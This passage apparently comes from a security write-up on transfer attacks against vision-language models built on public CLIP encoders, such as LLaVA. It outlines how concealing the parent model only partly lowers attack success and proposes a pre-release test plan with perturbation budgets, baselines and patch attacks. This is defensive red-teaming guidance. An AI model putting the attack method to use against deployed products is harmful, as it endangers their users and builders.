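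Concealing the parent model gives limited protection. In the tests on LLaVA in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, using a CLIP encoder other than LLaVA's own lowered the attacker's success rate by only about a third. An attacker who doesn't know the parent can also try the well-known public encoders one by one, or attack several together. Secrecy is more useful when the weights themselves are private, as with an encoder that the builder has changed substantially, but even then attacks may transfer.

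Before release, a builder can run tests that an outside attacker cannot. The first should attack the product using its own weights, with losses on both the features and the final output, to estimate the worst case. The builder should then compute perturbations for each image on the public CLIP parent, using several layers and random resizing, and test them on the product at budgets up to at least 8/255 and preferably 16/255. Random noise of the same size is needed as a baseline, and a visible patch should be tested as a different kind of attack.

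The builder could also repeat the transfer test with a separately trained encoder of the same architecture as the parent, to help choose a defence. If that encoder's perturbations do much less harm than the parent's, the product's weakness depends heavily on its parent's weights, and changing or concealing those weights should help. If they do nearly as much harm, the builder needs a defence that works against perturbations from any similar model.
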